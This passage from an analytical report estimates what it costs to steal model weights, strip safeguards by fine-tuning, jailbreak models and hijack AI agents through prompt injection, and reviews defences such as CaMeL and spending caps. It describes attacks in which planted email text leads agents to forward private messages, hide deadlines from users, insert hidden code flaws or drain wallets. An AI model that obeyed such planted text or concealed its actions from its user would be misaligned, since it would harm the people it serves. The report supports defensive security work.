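A competitor can also learn from a model by sending it many questions and using the answers, without entering the developer's network. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this could reveal some of the model's weights. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model, would cost less than $2,000.

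These 2024 prices are upper bounds on the cost of recovering one layer, a small fraction of a model, and they exclude the researchers' own work. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, so the prices are a poor guide to what an attacker would pay today. Brundage regards this kind of leak as a solvable problem of interface design. Nobody has shown that a similar method could recover a whole frontier model.

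Distillation, in which a copier trains a separate model on a stronger model's answers, is a more persistent problem. The new model has different weights but may share many of the stronger model's abilities. Developers can limit how many questions a user can ask from each account, a measure RAND includes in SL3, but a copier can open more accounts. Brundage notes that it seems hard to prevent distillation without making the product less useful, because copiers want the same answers that customers pay for.

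In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters quoted a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

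Brundage argued in 2025 that people sometimes overstate what distillation can achieve. He had not seen conclusive evidence that DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and even if it had, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. A copier who needs the full capability may therefore still want the weights, but one who can accept something slightly worse has to pay only for the queries and the training. The developer could spend heavily on guarding its data centres without raising that copier's costs.

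### Removing safeguards from stolen weights

A developer might hope that safeguards built into the weights would still work after a theft. Researchers test this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and recording how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the dangerous ability. They usually count training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly.

Ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps. A method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model in advance to resist such changes, held for hundreds of steps on a model with 8 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did much better by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learned it. Its models, with about 7 billion parameters, withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

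That is a large improvement in steps, but that much fine-tuning of a model that size probably costs only about $200. The models withstood it, so a successful attack could cost more, but the best published result gives no evidence of resistance to an attacker with, say, $10,000. The tests also use standard question sets as a stand-in for dangerous ability, and a model that recovers its score may not have recovered everything an attacker needs.

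Frontier models are far larger, so each step costs more. But a larger model may also need fewer examples to relearn a subject, and no one appears to have published measurements of how the total cost changes with model size. Even perfect tamper resistance can't force an attacker to spend more than it costs to train an equivalent model from scratch, because the attacker could train one instead. That limit keeps falling as training to a given standard gets cheaper.

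For most models, the cost of misusing stolen weights is mainly the cost of stealing them, because running them costs little. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It also noted that a leading model had already leaked permanently at least once, and arguably twice.

### Is strong protection worth its price?

Brundage's essay answers people he calls "security doomers", who believe that AI companies cannot stop sophisticated states or would slow their research too much by trying. He takes their reasons seriously. An attacker only has to succeed once, and a state may spend a great deal on an important target. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about $1 billion, which is the budget of an OC5 operation. Most of the burden on the defender is lost time. If a company's closest competitor is a few months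 behind, a measure that halved the pace of research would be commercially untenable.

He thinks developers can achieve this goal if they concentrate on protecting the weights of a few important models. Someone can memorise a research idea and repeat it in a sentence, but a large model's weights fill several terabytes. Almost nobody needs to handle the weights directly, since customers and most researchers only need the model's answers. A developer could therefore let answers leave a data centre while making it very difficult to get the weights out.

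Because model weights are such a large file, it is possible to calculate a minimum time for stealing them, much as a cryptographer would, which is rare in AI security. Suppose the weights occupy two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second. Copying everything through that connection would take at least 23 days. A limit of ten kilobytes per second would raise this to more than six years, but a thief who could use 100 connections, each with its own ten-kilobyte limit, would again need only 23 days. The minimum holds however skilled the thief is, but only for copying through the limited connections. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive or finding a less protected copy.

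RAND's experts had a heated debate about limits of this kind. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously obstruct legitimate use.

Brundage's target is to make stealing weights much more expensive than recreating them. This is an economic security argument in which the thief's alternative is to train an equivalent model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A successful OC4 operation with a budget of $10 million would obtain the weights for far less. Brundage expects training runs to become more expensive than Stuxnet, which would make theft more attractive and strong protection easier to justify.

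Comparing the cost of stealing a model with the cost of recreating it works best when the attacker is a rival state or company that could train its own. The comparison does not help against a criminal group that lacks the chips and staff to train one at any price. A state might also pay more to steal a model than to recreate it if theft got it the model six months earlier.

Brundage cites nuclear weapons and the secret keys that underpin secure websites as evidence that strong protection can coexist with everyday use. Governments have spent billions of dollars keeping nuclear weapons safe and ready for use, and companies routinely protect keys whose theft could cost billions. But a key is tiny and can stay inside a single device that performs one simple operation, whereas a model's weights have to be spread across many processors that serve customers all day. An owner would also soon notice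 that a warhead was missing, but might not notice the theft of weights, because the thief copies them and leaves the original in place.

The necessary hardware does not fully exist either. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that standard products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Many experts agreed that confidential computing was the most promising next step. It keeps data encrypted even while a processor is working on it, but it was not ready for production use. Two years later, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Gekker and colleagues conclude that no single company can address the threats from states. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that could profit from several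 of their recommendations, although Brundage also wants governments to share the cost.

Neither side can say how much strong protection would cost. RAND lists what SL4 requires but not what it costs, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would harm productivity most. They agreed more on which measures belonged in each level than on which contributed most to security. A developer that could afford only half of the SL4 measures would therefore have little guidance on which to choose.

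## What can limits on an AI agent's permissions guarantee?

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure and its safeguards intact, a customer can lose money because someone sent a deceptive email to the customer's AI agent. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, is possible because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden request and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to.

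The damage depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read email and display a summary might mislead its user, but it can't forward anything. One that controls a wallet might empty it. Some agents can run any command on a computer with all of their user's rights. Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the safety of such tools is very hard to reason about.

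A developer could therefore guarantee a minimum cost for hijacking the agent or a maximum gain for the hijacker. A spending limit provides only the second guarantee. If a wallet can pay out no more than $100 a day, the agent is as easy to hijack as before, but the hijacker gets at most $100 a day from that wallet.

Both guarantees affect whether an attack is profitable. As with a bounty, an attempt is worthwhile only if the prize, multiplied by the chance of winning it, exceeds the cost of the attempt. Here the prize is the most a hijacker can take. With a 1% chance and a $100 limit, an attempt is worth $1 on average. That would deter someone who had to pay $5 per attempt, but an email costs almost nothing to send. Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each had an agent with a $100 limit and the attack worked on 1% of them, the attacker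 would collect $1,000 on average. The limit protects each owner from a large loss, but it doesn't necessarily make the attack unprofitable.

### How often do agents follow planted instructions?

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that contestants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and handling medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

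Participants could either talk to the agent directly, as its user would, or plant instructions in material it would read. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. (A session can contain many attempts, so these rates are higher than one in 29.)

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per type of violation, the models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules tested. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models had broken nearly all of them. Because these attacks had already worked, the number of attempts measures how easily an attacker can reuse successful attacks, not how much work it takes to invent them.

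A later competition tested only planted instructions, and an attack usually succeeded only if the agent also hid what it had done from its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 200 attempts per success) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 12). Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked.

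The participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information a real attacker would usually have to find out. But they could not adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single exchange, but that bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants.

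### Why a success rate is not a price

Some developers now publish the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries. For Claude Opus 4.5, the chance was 4.7% after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic reports that on a newer set of attacks, the chance for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one try, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 tries, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reported.

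Not all developers publish such a series. VentureBeat reported in a mid-2026 comparison that Anthropic gave rates for repeated tries, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one type of agent, and Google published no injection test.

Dividing the cost of a try by these success rates gives a misleading estimate of what an attacker must spend, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. For Opus 4.5, a 4.7% chance of success implies about 21 tries per success. If all tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would succeed 99% of the time within 100 tries, but the measured rate was only 63%. An attacker who doesn't mind which agent they hijack can pick the easy ones and spend less than this estimate, while one who needs a particular agent may have to spend far more.

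The rate also varies with the agent's task. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that when it controlled a computer through the screen without additional safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries.

A more serious problem is that the rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains on the same 40 coding scenarios that it uses for the test. In 2026 it trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic's card gives the share of attempts that succeeded against four models, all with extended reasoning:

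| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5's rate rose 34-fold although the model had not changed. It went from the second most resistant of the four models against the earlier attacker to the least resistant against the stronger one. Anthropic considers the test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, because real attackers can't practise on the exact situation and every attempt risks detection. Even so, a developer that had based a lower bound on the 2.68% would have had to withdraw it.

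The results for Fable 5.1 show how one safeguard can weaken another. When a request triggers its cybersecurity filter, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Every successful attack in the stronger test came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have overstated the security of the product customers use.

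A price would need at least three quantities:

expected cost = F + c / p

F is the cost of developing the attack, c is the cost of each try (including the risk of getting caught), and p is the success rate. The system cards report only p. F could be most of the cost for an attacker who has to build something like Shade, or almost nothing for one who copies a published attack.

Even a success rate of zero in testing doesn't show that an attacker would fail no matter how much they spent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, though OpenAI had said the problem might never be fully solved. Fable 5.1 also had no failures in 110 browser scenarios with all its safeguards on. Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result shows resistance to attacks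 made for a different model. By the rule of three, 110 scenarios without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.7% in similar scenarios.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. The mechanism that enforces the limit must therefore not depend on the model's judgement. An instruction such as "never spend more than $100" does not cap spending, because a hijacked agent may ignore it.

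Anthropic's "auto mode", now the default in its coding agent Claude Code, uses two filters. One inspects incoming material for planted instructions, and the other blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic says an attacker would have to defeat both. But the filters are trained classifiers that can make mistakes, so they reduce the chance of harm without putting a limit on it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, replaces some of that judgement with fixed rules. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model extracts information from emails, documents or web pages, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. It checks each action against a security policy before carrying it out.

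Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting. The first model plans the steps without seeing the meeting notes, so text planted in them cannot add a step. The planted text could still supply a false email address for Bob, but the software records that the address came from the notes and can refuse to send a confidential document there or ask the user to confirm.

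The separation makes the agent less useful because the planning model can't read the material before deciding what to do. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. The loss of seven percentage points is modest, but it was measured on one set of tasks. The separation is less suited to tasks where the next step depends on what a document says.

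The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policies. Someone has to write them, and a user who must approve many actions may stop reading the requests. CaMeL also doesn't stop planted text from making a summary false, because a false summary need not involve a forbidden action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on adapting the design for businesses, adds that CaMeL's programs are hard to analyse in advance because they use a restricted form of Python, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

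Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which controls the flow of information to prevent planted instructions from taking effect, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Unlike a success rate, the rules in both designs hold however many times an attacker tries. The attacker would have to find an error in the software or a gap in the policy, and nobody has estimated what finding either would cost.

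### Spending limits and what they miss

Spending is the easiest permission to cap, because a wallet can add up an agent's payments and block any that would exceed the limit. In February 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched AI agent wallets that let owners set a maximum for each transaction and each session.

A spending limit on an agent's wallet caps what a hijacker can spend, provided the software works and the agent has no other way to pay. This guarantee is firmer than most in AI security, and it doesn't require an estimate of the attacker's skill. The maximum loss depends on the type of limit. A cap of $100 per transaction allows $10,000 in a hundred transactions, and a cap of $100 a day allows $3,000 if nobody notices for a month. The agent must also be unable to raise its own limit or open another wallet. An agent that can run any command on its owner's computer might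 find a saved bank password there, and the wallet's cap would then no longer limit the loss.

Many harms don't involve a payment. Forwarding a month of internal messages costs nothing, and the owner can't get them back. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a planted instruction makes an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. In another, a coding agent inserts a hidden flaw into the software it was asked to repair. The loss from either could be many times any sensible spending limit. A payment within the limit can also be forbidden, as in Zou and colleagues' test of whether a shopping agent would buy a gun for a 14-year-old.

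Capping leaks is harder than capping payments because an agent needs to use data to be helpful, and the value of a message depends on its content. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if an agent is isolated from most of a network but can still send email, a hijacker can get sensitive data out in a plausible-looking message. Checking where the data came from, as CaMeL does, prevents some of these leaks. Removing the permission to send email prevents all of them, but then the assistant can't answer email.

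### Paying to attack an agent, and deposits behind one

In one public game, attackers paid a known price for each attempt. In November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa put it in control of a pot of cryptocurrency and instructed it never to give the money away. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to persuade it to release the money. The fee started at $10 and rose by 0.78% with each message, and 70% of each fee went into the pot. The 482nd message succeeded, and its sender received about $47,000.

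By then a message cost more than $400, so another try was worthwhile for anyone who thought their chance of winning was above about 1%. Under the fee formula, all 482 messages would have cost about $53,000, slightly more than the prize. But the winner paid only for their own messages and could read everyone else's failed attempts. As with Anthropic's public trials, the crowd's total spending greatly overstates what the successful attacker paid.

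Freysa's designers also limited a hijacker's winnings to the pot, which was all the agent controlled. However, each failed attempt made the pot larger and the next attempt more attractive. Freysa at least charged a fee for each attempt, whereas strangers can write to an ordinary email agent for free.

Another idea is to back agents with deposits. ERC-8004, a standard that developers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed in 2025, sets up public registries of agents' identities, their clients' feedback and checks on their work. For more valuable tasks, it lets validators put up a deposit and rerun the agent's work to verify it. The registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026, but the standard leaves deposits and slashing to other protocols, so an agent can be registered without a deposit.

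A deposit gives an agent's owner or a validator a reason to be honest, but it does little to deter an outsider who hijacks the agent, because the hijacker would keep the gains while someone else lost the deposit. Slashing after the Ronin theft would have had this result. If the protocol pays confiscated deposits to the victims, the deposit works more like insurance, covering losses up to the amount deposited.

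### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, more than four times as much as from Bybit the year before. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. Within a week, Binance said the attackers had spent months preparing, during which they staged sham job interviews, altered a developer tool and took over some of the company's internal AI tools (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews*, 2026). Co-chief executive Richard Teng said Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets. The company also rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected with the affected engineers (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, 2026).

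Commentators disagreed about how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. The day after the theft, before Binance had explained what happened, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted Eric Schiffer's warning that it signalled a wave of AI hacking. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blamed employees who relied on AI to write software. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert said that the company's own AI tools had become part of the attack, and that the attack exposed weaknesses in how workplaces secure such tools as well as the danger of fake interviews.

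Binance's account also places the AI inside the company, as one of several things the attackers exploited. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the breach to an interview, and thieves were using fake job offers and tampered software against cryptocurrency companies long before AI agents existed. AI-assisted coding may have made the engineers easier to reach, but saying the breach happened because of it is too strong, since the operation took months and needed several other steps.

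An attacker who already controls an engineer's computer or credentials may not need prompt injection to misuse an AI tool, because they can give it instructions as the engineer would. A low injection success rate offers no protection in that case, but a strict limit on what the tool can access still does.

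## How quickly does AI make attacks cheaper?

An estimate of what an attacker must spend depends on the tools available at the time. AI now does some of the skilled work that attackers used to do themselves or pay others to do, so an estimate can become far too high within months.

### Why cheaper exploits put small targets at risk

An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of what one is worth to a criminal:

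value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Much of the cost of attacking a program doesn't depend on how many people use it, because the attacker has to understand the program before breaking it. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software. Obscure programs are often badly protected, but attacking them hasn't been worth the effort.

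Suppose an attacker makes $1 per victim and a program has 1,000 users. An exploit that costs $5,000 to develop would lose the attacker $4,000. If AI reduces the cost to $100, the attacker makes a $900 profit from the same exploit, even though the program is no weaker.

Carlini and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for flaws in the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19 of them, three of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw, excluding the researchers' time checking the reports. The model could not yet build working exploits itself.

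They considered such attacks still too expensive in 2025 but expected prices to keep falling. In another of their tests, finding passwords in old company emails, GPT-4o mini did better than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. OpenAI released the two models only 16 months apart.

AI's unreliability gives victims only limited protection. If a tenth of an attacker's exploits fail because the model hallucinated a flaw, the attacker loses about a tenth of the income.

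### Stealing from smart contracts in simulation

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often holds money, so researchers can measure in dollars what an exploit would yield. In 2025, Anthropic and the research training programme MATS built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. An AI agent gets a contract in a simulated environment, looks for a flaw and tries to take the funds. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550 million, according to CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security*.

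Models may have read about the older attacks during training. A fairer test used 34 contracts that attackers exploited after March 2025. CyberInsider reports that the models broke 19 of these and took $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for more than 90% of the money, so the total depends heavily on which contracts were in the sample.

The researchers also looked for unknown flaws in contracts in use. According to CryptoRank, they narrowed 9.4 million contracts to 2,849 by keeping only recent tokens with published code, real trades and at least $1,000 available to trade. GPT-5 found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that scanning all 2,849 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which leaves an average profit of $109 per exploit.

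Because the margin is so small, even a modest fall in prices would raise profit considerably. Halving the cost of running the model would have increased the total profit about ninefold, from $218 to $1,956. The $3,476 running cost excludes the cost of building the agent, but an attacker would pay that only once.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., May 2026) updated the test with 12 attacks from that year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 within eight tries each and took $35 million in simulated revenue, $15 million more than the next best model. It was the only model to reproduce the attack on Makina Finance, whose real attacker had borrowed $280 million. Simulated revenue had been doubling every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025.

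Revenue can't keep growing at that rate, because it would rise about 145,000-fold in a year and contracts hold a limited amount of money. Mythos Preview had already broken every contract in the new test, so a better model could beat its score only by taking more money from each one. The doubling time also measures what attackers could take rather than what they must spend, and the update doesn't give a new cost per contract.

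Models also became much better at building exploits for ordinary software. ExploitGym, a test from several universities, gives a model a description of a known flaw and two hours to exploit it. Of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 as intended, while Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier the same year, exploited 15. The main test switched off some defences that real systems use and didn't require the models to find the flaws, so it covers only part of the cost that Carlini and colleagues model.

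### How much skilled work can AI replace?

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software. The longest time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026.

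For an attacker, this could mean paying to run a model instead of hiring a specialist for several days. A 50% success rate is less of a problem if the attacker can easily tell whether an attempt worked and try again. But METR's tasks are not attacks, so its doubling time doesn't measure how fast the cost of an attack is falling.

Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. It is harder to check in advance whether a particular employee would accept a bribe than to check whether an exploit works. Estimates based on hours of technical work may therefore become outdated sooner than estimates based on the difficulty of recruiting an insider.

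### The RSA records

Factoring is a useful comparison because experts had a good idea beforehand of how much computing it would take. The 2020 record, RSA-250, took about 2,700 core-years, or one processor core running for 2,700 years. The computation used tens of thousands of machines and took a few months (Schneier 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team that factored RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

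Eric Lu factored RSA-260 in about two weeks of main computation. kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that the work took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth an estimated $414,000. (GPUs are the processors that also run most AI models.) Lu used the same algorithm as the 2020 team and heavily modified their software. AI coding agents from Lu's employer, Cognition, helped adapt the software to GPUs and tune it. Lu estimated that this made sieving, the longest stage, about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. Before Lu published the details, Scientific American had first reported that Lu seemingly used no AI.

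The computing would have cost $414,000 at market prices. Lu used idle capacity, so the extra cost to Cognition was much lower, though not zero, since a busy processor uses more electricity than an idle one. An outsider would have needed a budget in RAND's OC3 class, which goes up to $1 million, while someone with access to a company's idle GPUs needed permission and a coding agent.

Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports breaking the record again sixteen days later by factoring a number of 896 binary digits with Claude, but gives no cost. The 2020 record had lasted more than six years. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Weis works at Anthropic and also used idle GPUs.

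RSA keys of 2,048 bits remain safe from this method by a large margin. John D. Cook estimates that breaking one would take about ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost about $4 quadrillion, or roughly 40 times the world's GDP in 2023. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) uses a different calculation and puts the gap at a factor of 35 billion, measured from the larger RSA-896. The two estimates disagree, but under either one the margin would still be very large after a tenfold saving. The same saving would cut FAR.AI's $14,200 bound for a universal jailbreak to $1,420.

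Older 1,024-bit keys have a much smaller margin. Weis warned that many organisations with large fleets of GPUs could now break them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor such keys and another to forge signatures made with them.

### Waiting for an open model

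An attacker who can't afford to steal or jailbreak a closed model could wait for an open one of similar ability. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts the gap at about three months on December 3, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open model. Open models are cheap to jailbreak, so stealing or jailbreaking a closed one may gain an attacker only a few months.

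The expected release of an open model with the same capability limits what an attacker would pay to steal it. Suppose a capability is worth $50,000 a month to a criminal group, and an open model will offer it in four months. The group should pay no more than about $200,000 to get it now, even if it plans to use it for years. A developer could deter this group by making theft cost more than $200,000.

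But the group would still get the capability four months later. The open model makes the closed one less attractive to steal without making anyone safer from the group. The closed model's safeguards provide time, which is valuable only if others use it to prepare.

The limit is higher for attackers who always need the newest model, such as a state competing with the developer's country. It is also higher for someone who steals a model before its release, since researchers generally measure the gap from the closed model's release date.

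The average gap may also be wrong for a particular task. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. If the gap in the example were eight months, early access would be worth $400,000 instead of $200,000.

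The trend also depends on the measure. That comparison found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses a different index and finds the widest gap, almost ten months, for a DeepSeek model released a month before R1.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same tools, sometimes before attackers get them. Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic first provided Mythos Preview to defenders through Project Glasswing. They expected models of similar ability to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had limited time to find and repair flaws.

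The owner of a smart contract also has a cost advantage over an attacker. In the 2025 study, scanning 2,849 contracts turned up two exploitable flaws, so each flaw cost about $1,738 to find. An owner needs to scan only their own contract, which costs $1.22 on average. One scan can miss a flaw, but an owner could repeat it a hundred times for about $122.

Finding a flaw helps a defender only if somebody repairs it. Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws to the extensions' developers, but only one replied and fixed the problem. Many smart contracts can't be changed once they are on a blockchain, so the owner has to scan them before publication.

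A security fix can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can see a fix while users who haven't yet received the update are still exposed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders therefore seem likely to gain most where a well-staffed team maintains the software and can update it quickly. Small projects may end up worse off, because AI makes them worth attacking but doesn't give them anyone to make repairs. None of these studies measures the overall effect.

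### How often do the figures change?

Researchers have revised several of these measurements within about a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate of the doubling time, CryptoRank gives the original estimate for smart contracts, and Epoch AI gives another average for the gap between open and closed models.

| Measurement | Other published figure | More recent figure |
|---|---|---|
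| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | 7 months | 3.6 months (November 2026) |
| Doubling time of simulated smart-contract revenue | 1.3 months (2025) | 0.7 months (May 2026) |
| Average gap between open and closed models | 3 months | 4 months (since January 2026) |

A small change in doubling time makes a large difference to yearly growth. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

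Some revisions reflect changes in measurement as well as in AI. METR added longer tasks in early 2026 and removed flawed ones. Cheng and colleagues give the original study's doubling time for smart-contract revenue as 1.1 months, while CryptoRank reported 1.3 months.

No comparable series exists for the price of a jailbreak. If that price halved every four months, FAR.AI's $14,200 figure would fall to about $1,800 in a year. The price could also rise, just as the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed more time on the later of two models. To tell which is happening, a developer has to repeat the test with both current attack tools and the current model.

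## Which assumptions behind economic security hold for AI systems, and which fail?

A blockchain designer who relies on the cost of corruption exceeding the profit from it makes several assumptions. The attacker wants money. The prize has a limit, and the designer can measure it in the same unit as the cost. The attacker has a deposit to lose. The designer knows what moves the attacker can make. Somebody can stop or reverse the damage. The people who choose the protection also bear the loss if it fails. DeFi doesn't always meet these conditions, and AI systems meet fewer of them:

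| Assumption | Theft of weights | Jailbreaks | Hijacked agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker wants money | Often not: states may want the capability itself | Not for the worst misuse | Usually, if the agent can make payments |
| The gain is limited and in the same unit as the cost | Roughly, for a rival able to train its own model | No | Yes for capped payments, no for data |
| The attacker has a deposit to lose | Only insiders have something similar | Little more than an account | No |
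| The possible moves are known | Only for copying through a limited connection | No | Only where fixed rules control the agent's actions |
| Damage can be paused or reversed | No | The developer can block later use but can't take back answers | Some payments can be, leaks can't |
| Whoever sets the protection bears the loss | Partly | Mostly not | Yes for the owner's own limits, less so for the developer's filters |

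### Attackers who are not after a profit

People have paid for many attacks that could never earn the money back. Under economic security, a system counts as secure against such an attack if the attack costs anything at all, because the profit from corruption is zero.

Terrorists usually spend little. Levitt (2017) told a US congressional committee that the September 11 attacks cost about $500,000 and took years to plan. *The Threat of Small-Dollar Terrorism* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that the November 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130 people, probably cost no more than $10,000. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, reviewed 40 cells that had plotted attacks and estimated that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Half of the cells financed themselves entirely, and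 the most common source of money was members' salaries and savings.

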